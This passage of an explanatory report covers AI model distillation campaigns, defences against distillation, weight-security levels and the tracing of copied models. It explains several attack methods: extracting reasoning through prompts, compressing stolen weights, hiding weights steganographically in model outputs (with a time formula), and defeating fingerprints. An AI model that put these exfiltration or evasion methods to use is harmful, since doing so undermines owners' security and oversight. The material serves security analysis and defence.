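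This gives a copyist another reason to find out what a closed model started from. For example, Cursor built its Composer 2 on the open-weight Kimi K2.5, so a copyist who fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 on Composer 2's answers would start from the same weights and might pick up traits never mentioned in the answers. If the owner trained the model from scratch, a copyist could get the same starting point only from a leak of its early weights.

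The benefit to the copyist is unproven. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) lists experiments that transferred backdoors (hidden responses to a trigger) and the ability to predict the outputs of a small random network. It also says the animal experiments can't show whether a student acquires the teacher's preference or only the concept of the animal. Nobody has shown that number sequences can carry something as complicated as programming skill. A copyist might inherit mainly quirks and faults, which filtering the text wouldn't remove.

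### The price of a billion tokens

List prices for closed models vary widely, but $25 per million output tokens is a reasonable figure for a strong model. Anthropic charged that much for Claude Opus 4.5 at its launch in November 2025. At that price, a billion output tokens cost $25,000, plus a smaller charge for the prompts.

The cost of running stolen weights depends on the size of the model and how efficiently the thief can run it. In early 2025 DeepSeek reported that each of its eight-chip servers produced about 14,800 output tokens per second, and it put the cost of a chip at $2 per hour. At that speed, a server would produce a billion tokens in 19 hours for about $300. DeepSeek's engineers, who knew the model well, reached that speed by spreading it over many servers.

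Suppose a thief has a model of the same size as DeepSeek's, with 671 billion parameters at 8 bits each. The weights take up 671 GB, which fits on two servers with eight 80 GB chips each. If the thief pays $3 per chip-hour and gets a quarter of DeepSeek's speed per server, the two servers produce 7,400 tokens per second. A billion tokens take about 37.5 hours and cost $1,800, about a fourteenth of the list price.

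Market prices provide a rough check on the estimate. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites a congressional finding that American models can cost up to 30 times more per token than Chinese ones. A thirtieth of $25,000 is $833, the same order of magnitude as the estimate, though Chinese developers may be selling below cost. Uren notes that the congressional report doesn't evaluate companies' costs of running these models themselves.

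A saving of $23,000 hardly matters to a company that spends millions on training. Even 16 billion tokens would cost only $400,000 at the list price, and distillers can pay less. The security agencies that investigated the Chinese companies say the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them. The saving would matter to a thief who wanted a trillion tokens, which would cost $25 million at the list price but $1.8 million to generate by running the weights.

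The bigger advantage of stolen weights is that the owner can't ban the thief's accounts, limit the number of queries or secretly alter the answers. The thief also gets every logit and all of the model's written reasoning, which many services hide from customers. But someone with a working copy of the teacher already has its abilities, so distillation would only help to make a version that is cheaper to run or harder to recognize.

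### The accusations of 2026

US companies have complained about distillation for some time. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that Microsoft researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly linked to DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface. In 2026 the complaints became much more detailed.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

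| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for reinforcement learning, replies that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and coordinating tools |

Anthropic says it identified the companies through internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It was still watching MiniMax's campaign in progress when it released a new model, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The same month, OpenAI told the House committee on competition with China that it saw signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models, according to Defense One (2026).

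The White House responded on 23 April with memorandum NSTM-4, which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent to the heads of federal agencies. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes the memorandum's claim that foreign entities use "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and techniques for getting around a model's restrictions. The memorandum named no company. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that the administration planned to share intelligence with US companies and help them develop defences. The day before the memorandum, a House committee had advanced a bill that would authorize sanctions on those responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

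On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published advisory AA26-251A, which deals with large-scale distillation of American models by Chinese companies. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. They also say the companies bought access through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that hide where requests come from.

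A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The ministry also said that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

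In a report published on 20 November, the House committees on homeland security and on competition with China found that much of China's apparent progress in AI "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". They made 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

### How much of this outsiders can check

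The public evidence that Chinese developers train on American models' answers is strong, because some of them report it in published papers. The Straits Times cites papers by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Alibaba and the delivery company Meituan. These papers show that the practice is common, but they describe fairly small projects and don't support the claims about fraudulent accounts.

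Outsiders have to rely on the accusers for those claims. Anthropic describes its methods in general terms but doesn't publish the account records. It also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling chips to China. Its account is still credible, because it gives separate figures for each company and says that in some cases other firms saw the same actors on their platforms.

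The advisory names many models but doesn't show how the agencies identified them, and parts of it are careless. It lists the models that DeepSeek used "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1, but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek had released the original V3 and R1 by January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. Later versions of V3 and R1 could explain some of the entries, but not the models released after mid-2025. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 models on the advisory's list for Moonshot, but two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, are the same model.

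The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. They are right about how people used the number, but DeepSeek had already said in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research. The agencies write only that the campaigns happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", and The Next Web rightly warns against reading that as a claim that the government directed them.

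The House report draws on the September advisory, so it isn't fully independent evidence. The committees gathered documents from three American companies that use Chinese models. Those documents can show why the companies chose the models, but not how Chinese developers trained them. The committees also received classified briefings, so they may have better evidence than the public does.

It is hard to judge how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering and model design. Judging by Anthropic's figures, the contribution probably differed between companies. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude are fewer than a fifth of the examples it used to teach reasoning to the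 Qwen model, while MiniMax's 13 million could have supplied a large part of the data for a model's later training. These figures cover only Claude, so either company may have collected much more from other models.

American companies have used rivals' outputs too. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. That doesn't excuse using fraudulent accounts, but it supports the Chinese ministry's point that distillation is common in the industry.

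### Did any of it depend on a leak?

Nothing in the public record of these campaigns indicates that the companies used a leaked architecture or leaked weights. Anthropic and the agencies describe accounts, resellers and prompts, which involve the same black-box access that customers have. Of the models on the agencies' lists, only gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, had weights that were available to Moonshot.

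Some news coverage blurs the difference between distilling a model and stealing its weights. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes NSTM-4 as saying that foreign entities break into US networks to extract models. The passage that ASIS International quotes instead describes the use of disguised accounts to extract a model's capabilities. The Examiner also reports Kratsios's view that the resulting models don't have the full abilities of the originals. One would expect this from distillation, whereas a thief with the weights would have all of the original's abilities.

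The companies most wanted to know how the American models reasoned. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it out step by step. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too. Leaked weights would have given them the reasoning directly, but knowing the number of layers or the hidden dimension would not have helped.

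### Hiding the reasoning or altering the answers

Many services hide token probabilities and show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, partly to make their answers less useful for distillation, as *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) explains. This removes the most valuable training text, but the prompts that Anthropic observed partly get around it by asking the model to write out its reasoning. That text may differ from the model's original reasoning, but a student model can still learn from it if the steps lead to the right answer. Hiding the reasoning also prevents honest customers from checking how a model reached its conclusions.

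Antidistillation sampling lets a service show a teacher model's reasoning while making it harmful for a student model to learn from. The service uses a small model in place of the unknown student to estimate which tokens would make a student worse at a chosen task. It then adds a bonus to the logits of those tokens when the teacher generates text. Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and learning the second would harm a student most. Adding 1 to its logit changes the probabilities to 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13, so a token that was already plausible becomes the most likely. The service can adjust the size of the bonus to balance protection against text quality.

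A bonus that is too large damages the text. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives an example in which the method responded to a school-level mathematics problem with malformed fragments and switched between languages. In other cases the final answer stayed correct but the reasoning became incoherent. The paper proposes a variant and gives an example where it produced cleaner text. The method in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to change only short but influential parts of the reasoning, because an attacker who notices poisoned answers can discard them.

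The attacker can also repair the student after distillation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests antidistillation sampling at three strengths by distilling the poisoned reasoning into a model with half a billion parameters and then applying reinforcement learning. The conclusion in its title is plausible, since reinforcement learning rewards right answers regardless of how the student was trained before. The repair works only if the poisoned student still gets some answers right, and the test used a very small student. Still, the companies that distil American models already use reinforcement learning, so a defence that fails against it does little to stop them.

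The September advisory recommends simpler changes for suspected distillers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists varying the style of answers, limiting the depth of the reasoning and quietly switching the customer to a weaker model. Warning signs include accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that immediately reach their maximum use. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing why. That is a serious problem for a business that relies on the service, and AI companies should at least require strong evidence before making these changes.

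### The knowledge honeypot

Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, propose wasting the attacker's queries instead. Their defence targets attackers who choose each new question from topics in the previous answers. It works as follows:

1. The service prepares 1,500 true but useless facts, such as obsolete medical theories, and links each to at least three others.
2. It scores each query for signs of extraction, such as length, words like "define", and how long the session has lasted.
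3. Once the score passes a threshold, the service adds a mention of a useless topic to each answer.
4. If the attacker asks about that topic, the reply mentions more of the same kind, and the attacker spends more and more queries on them.

The defence was tested on GPT-4.1, with Llama 3.1 8B as the copy. After 500 queries without the defence, the copy agreed with the original on 62.3% of the questions in MedQA, a medical licensing exam test. With the defence, agreement was 54.1%. Average agreement across five medical, financial and legal tests fell from 44.0% to 37.8%. The defence wrongly flagged none of 8,242 ordinary questions.

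That is a modest reduction, and an attacker can easily avoid most of it. Splitting the 500 queries over 20 sessions shrank the reduction on MedQA to 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.4, so there may have been no real reduction. Attackers who prepared their questions in advance were barely affected. The formula for the score also includes the attacker's total number of queries, which a real service wouldn't know.

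The campaigns Anthropic described fit these weaknesses closely. Distillers sent variations of prepared prompts across hundreds of coordinated accounts, and the 16 million exchanges averaged fewer than 700 per account. Dai and Dong's largest test used 2,000 queries. They suggest adding up suspicion over an account instead of a session, but a service facing thousands of accounts would first have to work out which ones belong together. Checking customers' identities and comparing behaviour across accounts therefore seem more promising than planting useless facts, although Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replacing those Anthropic banned.

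## Protecting weight files and tracing copies

Defences against distillation don't help if someone takes the weight file itself, so owners also try to keep the file from leaking and to recognize copies if it does.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, based partly on interviews with 32 experts. The methods range from cracking passwords and bribing staff to tampering with a supplier's equipment and armed break-ins. A strong defence against one method may not stop another, so a company with excellent software security can still lose a backup copy that it forgot to protect. RAND judged eight of the 38 to be feasible only for capable states.

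RAND also defines five security levels, each by the attackers it should usually stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Login with a second factor, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of every copy |
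| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that makes the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outbound data, encryption during use, four layers |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | An isolated network, eight layers |

RAND considered level 5 out of reach in 2024. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses that nobody has tested against real spies.

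The levels cover only weights. An architecture is harder to protect because many engineers need to know it, and one of them can leave with it memorized. In a later report, RAND lists 44 ways to steal the know-how behind AI models and says this know-how is harder to protect than weights because it is spread so widely.

### What the companies say about themselves

AI companies don't publicly state which of RAND's security levels they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. Outsiders can only compare the companies' policies with RAND's definitions.

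Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, from May 2025, describes more than 100 security controls. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and the company's computers run only programs on an approved list. In the accompanying report, Anthropic says the controls protect weights against attackers who don't work for a state. The underlying policy covers attacks by crime groups, corporate spies and employees, which is close to RAND's level 3, but not by insiders who are sophisticated or have been recruited by a state.

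A LessWrong post, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, argues that the company falls short even of this. Anthropic's models run in other large companies' data centres, and the post counts those companies' staff among the possible corporate spies. An Anthropic employee replied that they had the impression the company is highly protected against such people too. Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the data centre companies' security arrangements.

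Google's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels as targets. The February 2025 version recommends level 2 for models with certain dangerous cyber or biological abilities and level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations don't show which level Google has reached. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists types of security control without using RAND's scale.

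In September 2026 Congressman Ro Khanna was still asking these companies to describe their defences, which suggests that outsiders have been able to verify little about them. Another RAND report examines how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards, and concludes that enforcement requires both penalties for violations and someone to check compliance.

### Fewer copies, and encryption during use

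The most basic protection is to give fewer people and machines access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts said that weights can't be secure unless at most a few dozen people have access, while others called that limit unnecessary or unworkable. As a compromise, RAND suggests that staff work with the model through software that runs their experiments without giving them the file.

This helps only if there are no other copies. According to the FAR.AI talk, some researchers still had weights on their laptops. An employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an old Mistral model, and restricting Mistral's own staff would not have prevented that.

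Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted except inside an enclave or a GPU with similar protection. The chip first sends a separate server a signed statement of what software it is running, and the server releases the decryption key only if that software is on its approved list. Someone who copies the machine's memory then gets only encrypted data.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next step, though RAND said in mid-2024 that it wasn't ready for commercial use. Confidential computing doesn't stop an attacker who takes over the approved software, and a machine's operator can still learn a model's architecture by timing an enclave's instructions.

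### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A model's size offers some protection, because a thief who can't carry the file out on a drive has to send it over the network. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB can leave a data centre, no attack can take more than 10 GB. Anthropic has introduced preliminary limits of this sort.

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it at a million bits per second takes 8 million seconds, or 93 days. The table also shows the time if the thief compresses the file first.

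| Limit on outbound data | Whole file | 14 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million bits per second | 93 days | 6.6 days | 22 hours |
| 10 million bits per second | 9.3 days | 16 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 100 million bits per second | 22 hours | 1.6 hours | 13 minutes |

According to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), compression on this scale may be possible. A thief can compress a model much further than a company that compresses it for customers, because the company needs the model to keep running fast, while the thief can repair the damage later with extra training.

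The researchers split the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the number of its closest match in a list of typical groups. With eight weights per group and 256 entries in the list, each number takes up 8 bits, or one bit per weight. They then compressed the differences between the original groups and their matches in the same way.

Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, to 1.15 bits per weight. They call this 16-fold compression, but from 16 bits it is about 14-fold. After repair, the model scored 54.9% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original. Its average loss in predicting text also rose from 3.28 to 3.69, which means it gave the correct next token about a third less probability.

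The larger Qwen2-7B did worse, but it also got much less repair training. It fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.5 bits per weight, and lost five points even at 3 bits. The claim that thieves could reach 100-fold compression is based on Llama 3 70B, whose weights changed little on average when the researchers compressed them 160-fold. The researchers didn't run the compressed model to see whether it still worked, so 14-fold is a safer figure for planning.

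The saving also depends on the original format. If a terabyte file already stores its weights at 4 bits each, reducing them to 1.15 bits makes it only 3.5 times smaller.

### Hiding the weights in ordinary answers

If the company blocks unusual traffic, a thief inside the server could hide the weights in the model's answers to fake customers, for example through slight changes of wording. Brown and colleagues estimate the time in days as

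T = M × c / (E × N × s)

Here M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction that remains after compression, E is the data each user receives per day, N is the number of fake users, and s is the share of each answer that can hold hidden data. They assume a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights, 200,000 fake users a day, a hidden share of 10% and a 0.1% chance per day that the company notices. The table applies their formula, with the chance of finishing unnoticed in brackets.

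| What each user receives per day | No compression | 32 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days (0.2%) | 188 days (83%) |
| Ten pages and one picture | 118 days (89%) | 3.7 days (99.6%) |

Pictures make a bigger difference than compression, so a company could gain a lot by generating them on machines that don't hold the language model's weights. The assumptions favour the thief. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts across three distillation campaigns, and a thief with that many would need over four years to extract the compressed model as text. The researchers acknowledge that the chance of detection wouldn't stay at 0.1% if so many accounts were behaving oddly.

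A limit on outbound data can't go below what honest customers need. Ten pages a day for each of 100 million people would total 3 TB of text a day, nearly the size of the 3.6 TB model. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* therefore proposes compressing the answers before sending them, since text compresses much better than weights. In a stricter version, the most capable model sends only a few bits at a time to a weaker model, which writes the full answer.

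*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model would really have produced the answers being sent, which leaves less room for hidden data. It also recommends that the server send a message only in reply to a request. Some of RAND's experts thought output limits were extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to customers. The arithmetic supports the first view for services that send only text.

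Brown and colleagues tried two ways to make weights harder to steal. The first, training a model to resist compression, made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. The second repeatedly changes the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. For example, the owner can double one matrix and halve the next. An attacker can largely undo such changes by working with the product of the two matrices, which stays the same. Rebuilding a whole model this way proved much harder than rebuilding one layer, so the method may at least delay an attacker.

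### Marks hidden in the weights

An owner can change a model's weights slightly to record who received a copy. Suppose the owner hides one binary digit in 10,000 weights with a typical size of 1. A secret key assigns each weight a plus or a minus. To record a 1, the owner adds 0.06 to every weight assigned a plus and subtracts 0.06 from every weight assigned a minus. To record a 0, the owner does the reverse.

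To read the digit, the owner multiplies each weight by its sign from the key and adds up the results. The original values mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 100, positive or negative, while the marks add up to 600. Without the key, a change of 0.06 to each weight is hard to notice.

Brown and colleagues used this approach to hide 128 bits that record when and where someone made the copy, plus error-correcting bits. Marking a layer took a tenth of a second. After they fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and they still recovered all 128. They don't report a false-alarm rate, but in theory an unrelated file would match a given 128-bit mark less than once in 10³⁸ tries.

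The test was easy, since many developers fine-tune on far more text. The researchers also marked only one layer and didn't try to remove the mark. Two customers with differently marked copies could subtract one from the other to find the marked weights. Merging weakens a mark but may not erase it. In the example, averaging the marked model with an unmarked relative would reduce the 600 to 300, still well above 100.

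Mistral didn't describe the watermark in miqu, its leaked model, so outsiders can't judge how well the watermark survived quantization. A different watermark for each customer would have shown whose copy leaked.

### Fingerprints in a model's answers

If a thief runs the copy behind an interface, the owner can't read its weights and has to rely on its answers. LLMmap, a tool from 2024, sends a service eight queries and identifies which of 42 known models it runs with over 95% accuracy. That is useful for reconnaissance, but an error rate of several percent is too high to support an accusation of theft.

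Owners can get stronger evidence by planting a fingerprint in advance, such as a secret question with an odd answer. If an unrelated model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each odd answer, it would have a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of answering five independent questions correctly. But a thief might notice the odd answers. *EverTracer* (2025) instead trains the model on ordinary text and later checks whether the suspect model gives that text unusually high probability. The check requires log-probabilities, which many services hide. In one comparison, the training lowered average accuracy on 16 tests from 53.5% to 53.4% or 51.5%, depending on the text.

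Fingerprints often work well until someone tries to defeat them. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) designed attacks that completely bypassed ten recent schemes while keeping the models useful. Failing to find a planted fingerprint is therefore weak evidence that a model was not copied, though finding one is still good evidence that it was.

### Testing two weight files for a common origin

When the weight files of both the original model and the suspected copy are available, the owner can test for copying without having planted a marker in the original. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the fact that the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If two models started from different random weights, neuron 17 of one doesn't correspond to neuron 17 of the other. Fine-tuning changes the neurons but not their order, so neuron 17 of a fine-tuned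 copy still corresponds to neuron 17 of the original.

The test pairs each neuron with the most similar one in the other model and checks whether the pairs are in the same order. With three neurons, unrelated models would match perfectly once in six tries. A layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 neurons, so even a partial match is extremely unlikely to occur by chance. The result is a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least this well. If the owner's model was randomly initialized and trained in the usual way, the owner can set the false-alarm rate exactly. A threshold of 0.01 falsely flags 1% of unrelated models.

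Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, over a third of what its ancestor had received. The test also confirmed that miqu shares an origin with Llama 2 70B, with a p-value too small for the computer to represent. Two unrelated models of the same shape gave p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. The miqu result supports Mistral's account of how it made the model, but the test couldn't have identified the customer, since every customer's copy has the same ancestor.

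A thief can defeat this test by shuffling the neurons. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for a common type of layer in which two matrices each have a row for every neuron. Shuffling has to rearrange both matrices in the same way, so the test pairs the two models' neurons using one matrix, then the other, and compares the results. It also worked when the researchers retrained any single block of neurons from scratch. It lacks the first test's guarantee, but showed no sign of excess false alarms on 141 pairs of unrelated models. In a separate trial with two models that differed only in their random start and the order of their data, one of four results was 0.027, which would be a false alarm at the common threshold of 0.05, though related models gave values very close to zero.

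*AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) classified 60 related and 90 unrelated model pairs without a mistake, in under 30 seconds per calculation. With only 90 unrelated pairs, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. *modelDNA* (2026) also reports no false alarms, but its developer chose the thresholds to achieve this on the same benchmarks, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on new models.

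The table compares the three approaches. The entries on merging and distillation for the first two are inferences from how the methods work.

| | Fine-tuning | Merging | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark in the weights | Survived 1.2 million tokens | Weakens it | Removes it |
| Planted fingerprint in the answers | Can weaken it | Can weaken it | Removes it unless the training answers contain it |
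| Test for a common origin | Survived 750 billion tokens | Can find the shared layers | Treats the student as unrelated |

A dishonest owner can also try to claim someone else's model. *SELF* (2025) shows that two earlier fingerprints, REEF and HuRef, depend on the inputs the tester chooses. With specially selected tokens, HuRef made the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B look like a relative of Llama 2 7B. A court or journalist should therefore ask who chose the test inputs.

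### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later a group called HonestAGI claimed on GitHub that Huawei had built it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen2.5-14B's licence allowed others to build on it if they gave credit, but Huawei had presented Pangu Pro MoE as its own work, trained on its own Ascend chips.

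*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares models by how widely their attention weights vary. It calculates the standard deviation of the weights in each of four attention matrices in every layer, which gives four curves per model that run from the first layer to the last. It then measures how well the curves of two models correlate, where 1 means that they have exactly the same shape.

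| Attention matrix | Correlation of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

Most other pairs among the 12 models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves also matched closely for models with a known common origin, including a mixture of experts that Alibaba made from an ordinary Qwen model.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab as saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". Critics had also found a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code, zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost. The lab said it had used other open-source code in line with the usual rules, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*.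 The notice shows that Huawei reused code, but developers often reuse code without reusing weights.

The accusation's main technical weakness is that its method discards almost all the evidence. A query matrix in Qwen2.5-14B has about 26 million weights, and the method reduces them to one number. Two smooth curves can easily correlate by chance. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, 11, 13, 14 have a correlation of 0.99 only because both rise. If training tends to make the weights vary more in later layers, unrelated models could look alike.

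Critics on GitHub reported high correlations for other pairs of models too. In reply, HonestAGI's *LLM Fingerprint* conceded that some models overlap in the value and output matrices, which gave two of the three highest results for Pangu. But it argued that Pangu also matched Qwen in its other components, and that so many coincidences were unlikely. That argument has some force, but the components of a network train together, so their matches aren't independent evidence.

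Neither side was fully reliable. The paper gives Pangu's training text as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another, and zhangxinyue describes the paper's author as unnamed, although the paper lists six names. According to The Decoder, HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub. South China Morning Post's *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags* reports that whistle-blowers also accused Huawei, but Alibaba owns that newspaper.

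The correlation justified an investigation, but it doesn't prove that Huawei copied Qwen. Both weight files were public and the method takes a few lines of code, so *modelDNA* isn't quite right that the dispute lacked a calculation anyone could repeat. However, the method's false-alarm rate was unknown. A test that compares individual neurons, as Zhu and colleagues' does, would be much more convincing.

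### What trade-secret law protects

US law protects information as a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unpublished weights, architectures, training methods and datasets can all qualify. Access controls therefore support a legal claim as well as helping to prevent theft, because an owner who left a file open to everyone may have no trade secret to defend. Linwei Ding's conviction for taking Google's chip and software files shows that the law covers more than weights.

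Trade secret law forbids learning a secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breaking a promise of confidentiality. It allows independent discovery and reverse engineering (working out how a lawfully obtained product operates). Someone who measures a model's hidden dimension through a paid interface can therefore argue that this was lawful, though the terms of service may forbid it.

Large-scale copying through an interface is legally riskier. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that using a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. An AI company could make the same argument about millions of answers from its model. It would still have to show which secret the answers revealed, and a model's ability to write good code isn't obviously a secret.

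An owner who publishes information loses trade secret protection for it. OpenAI can't claim the architecture of gpt-oss as a secret, but it can still protect the training data and methods it withheld. If a thief publishes the information, the owner can also lose protection against everyone else, although the thief remains liable. In 2004 a California appeals court lifted an order against a man who had reposted a program for unlocking DVDs, because the program had already spread so widely that the information was probably no longer secret.

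Speed matters after a leak. If only a few people have seen a configuration file, the owner can ask a court to order them not to use or share it. Once thousands have downloaded it, the owner can usually pursue only the person who leaked it and those who, when they got it, knew or should have known it was stolen.
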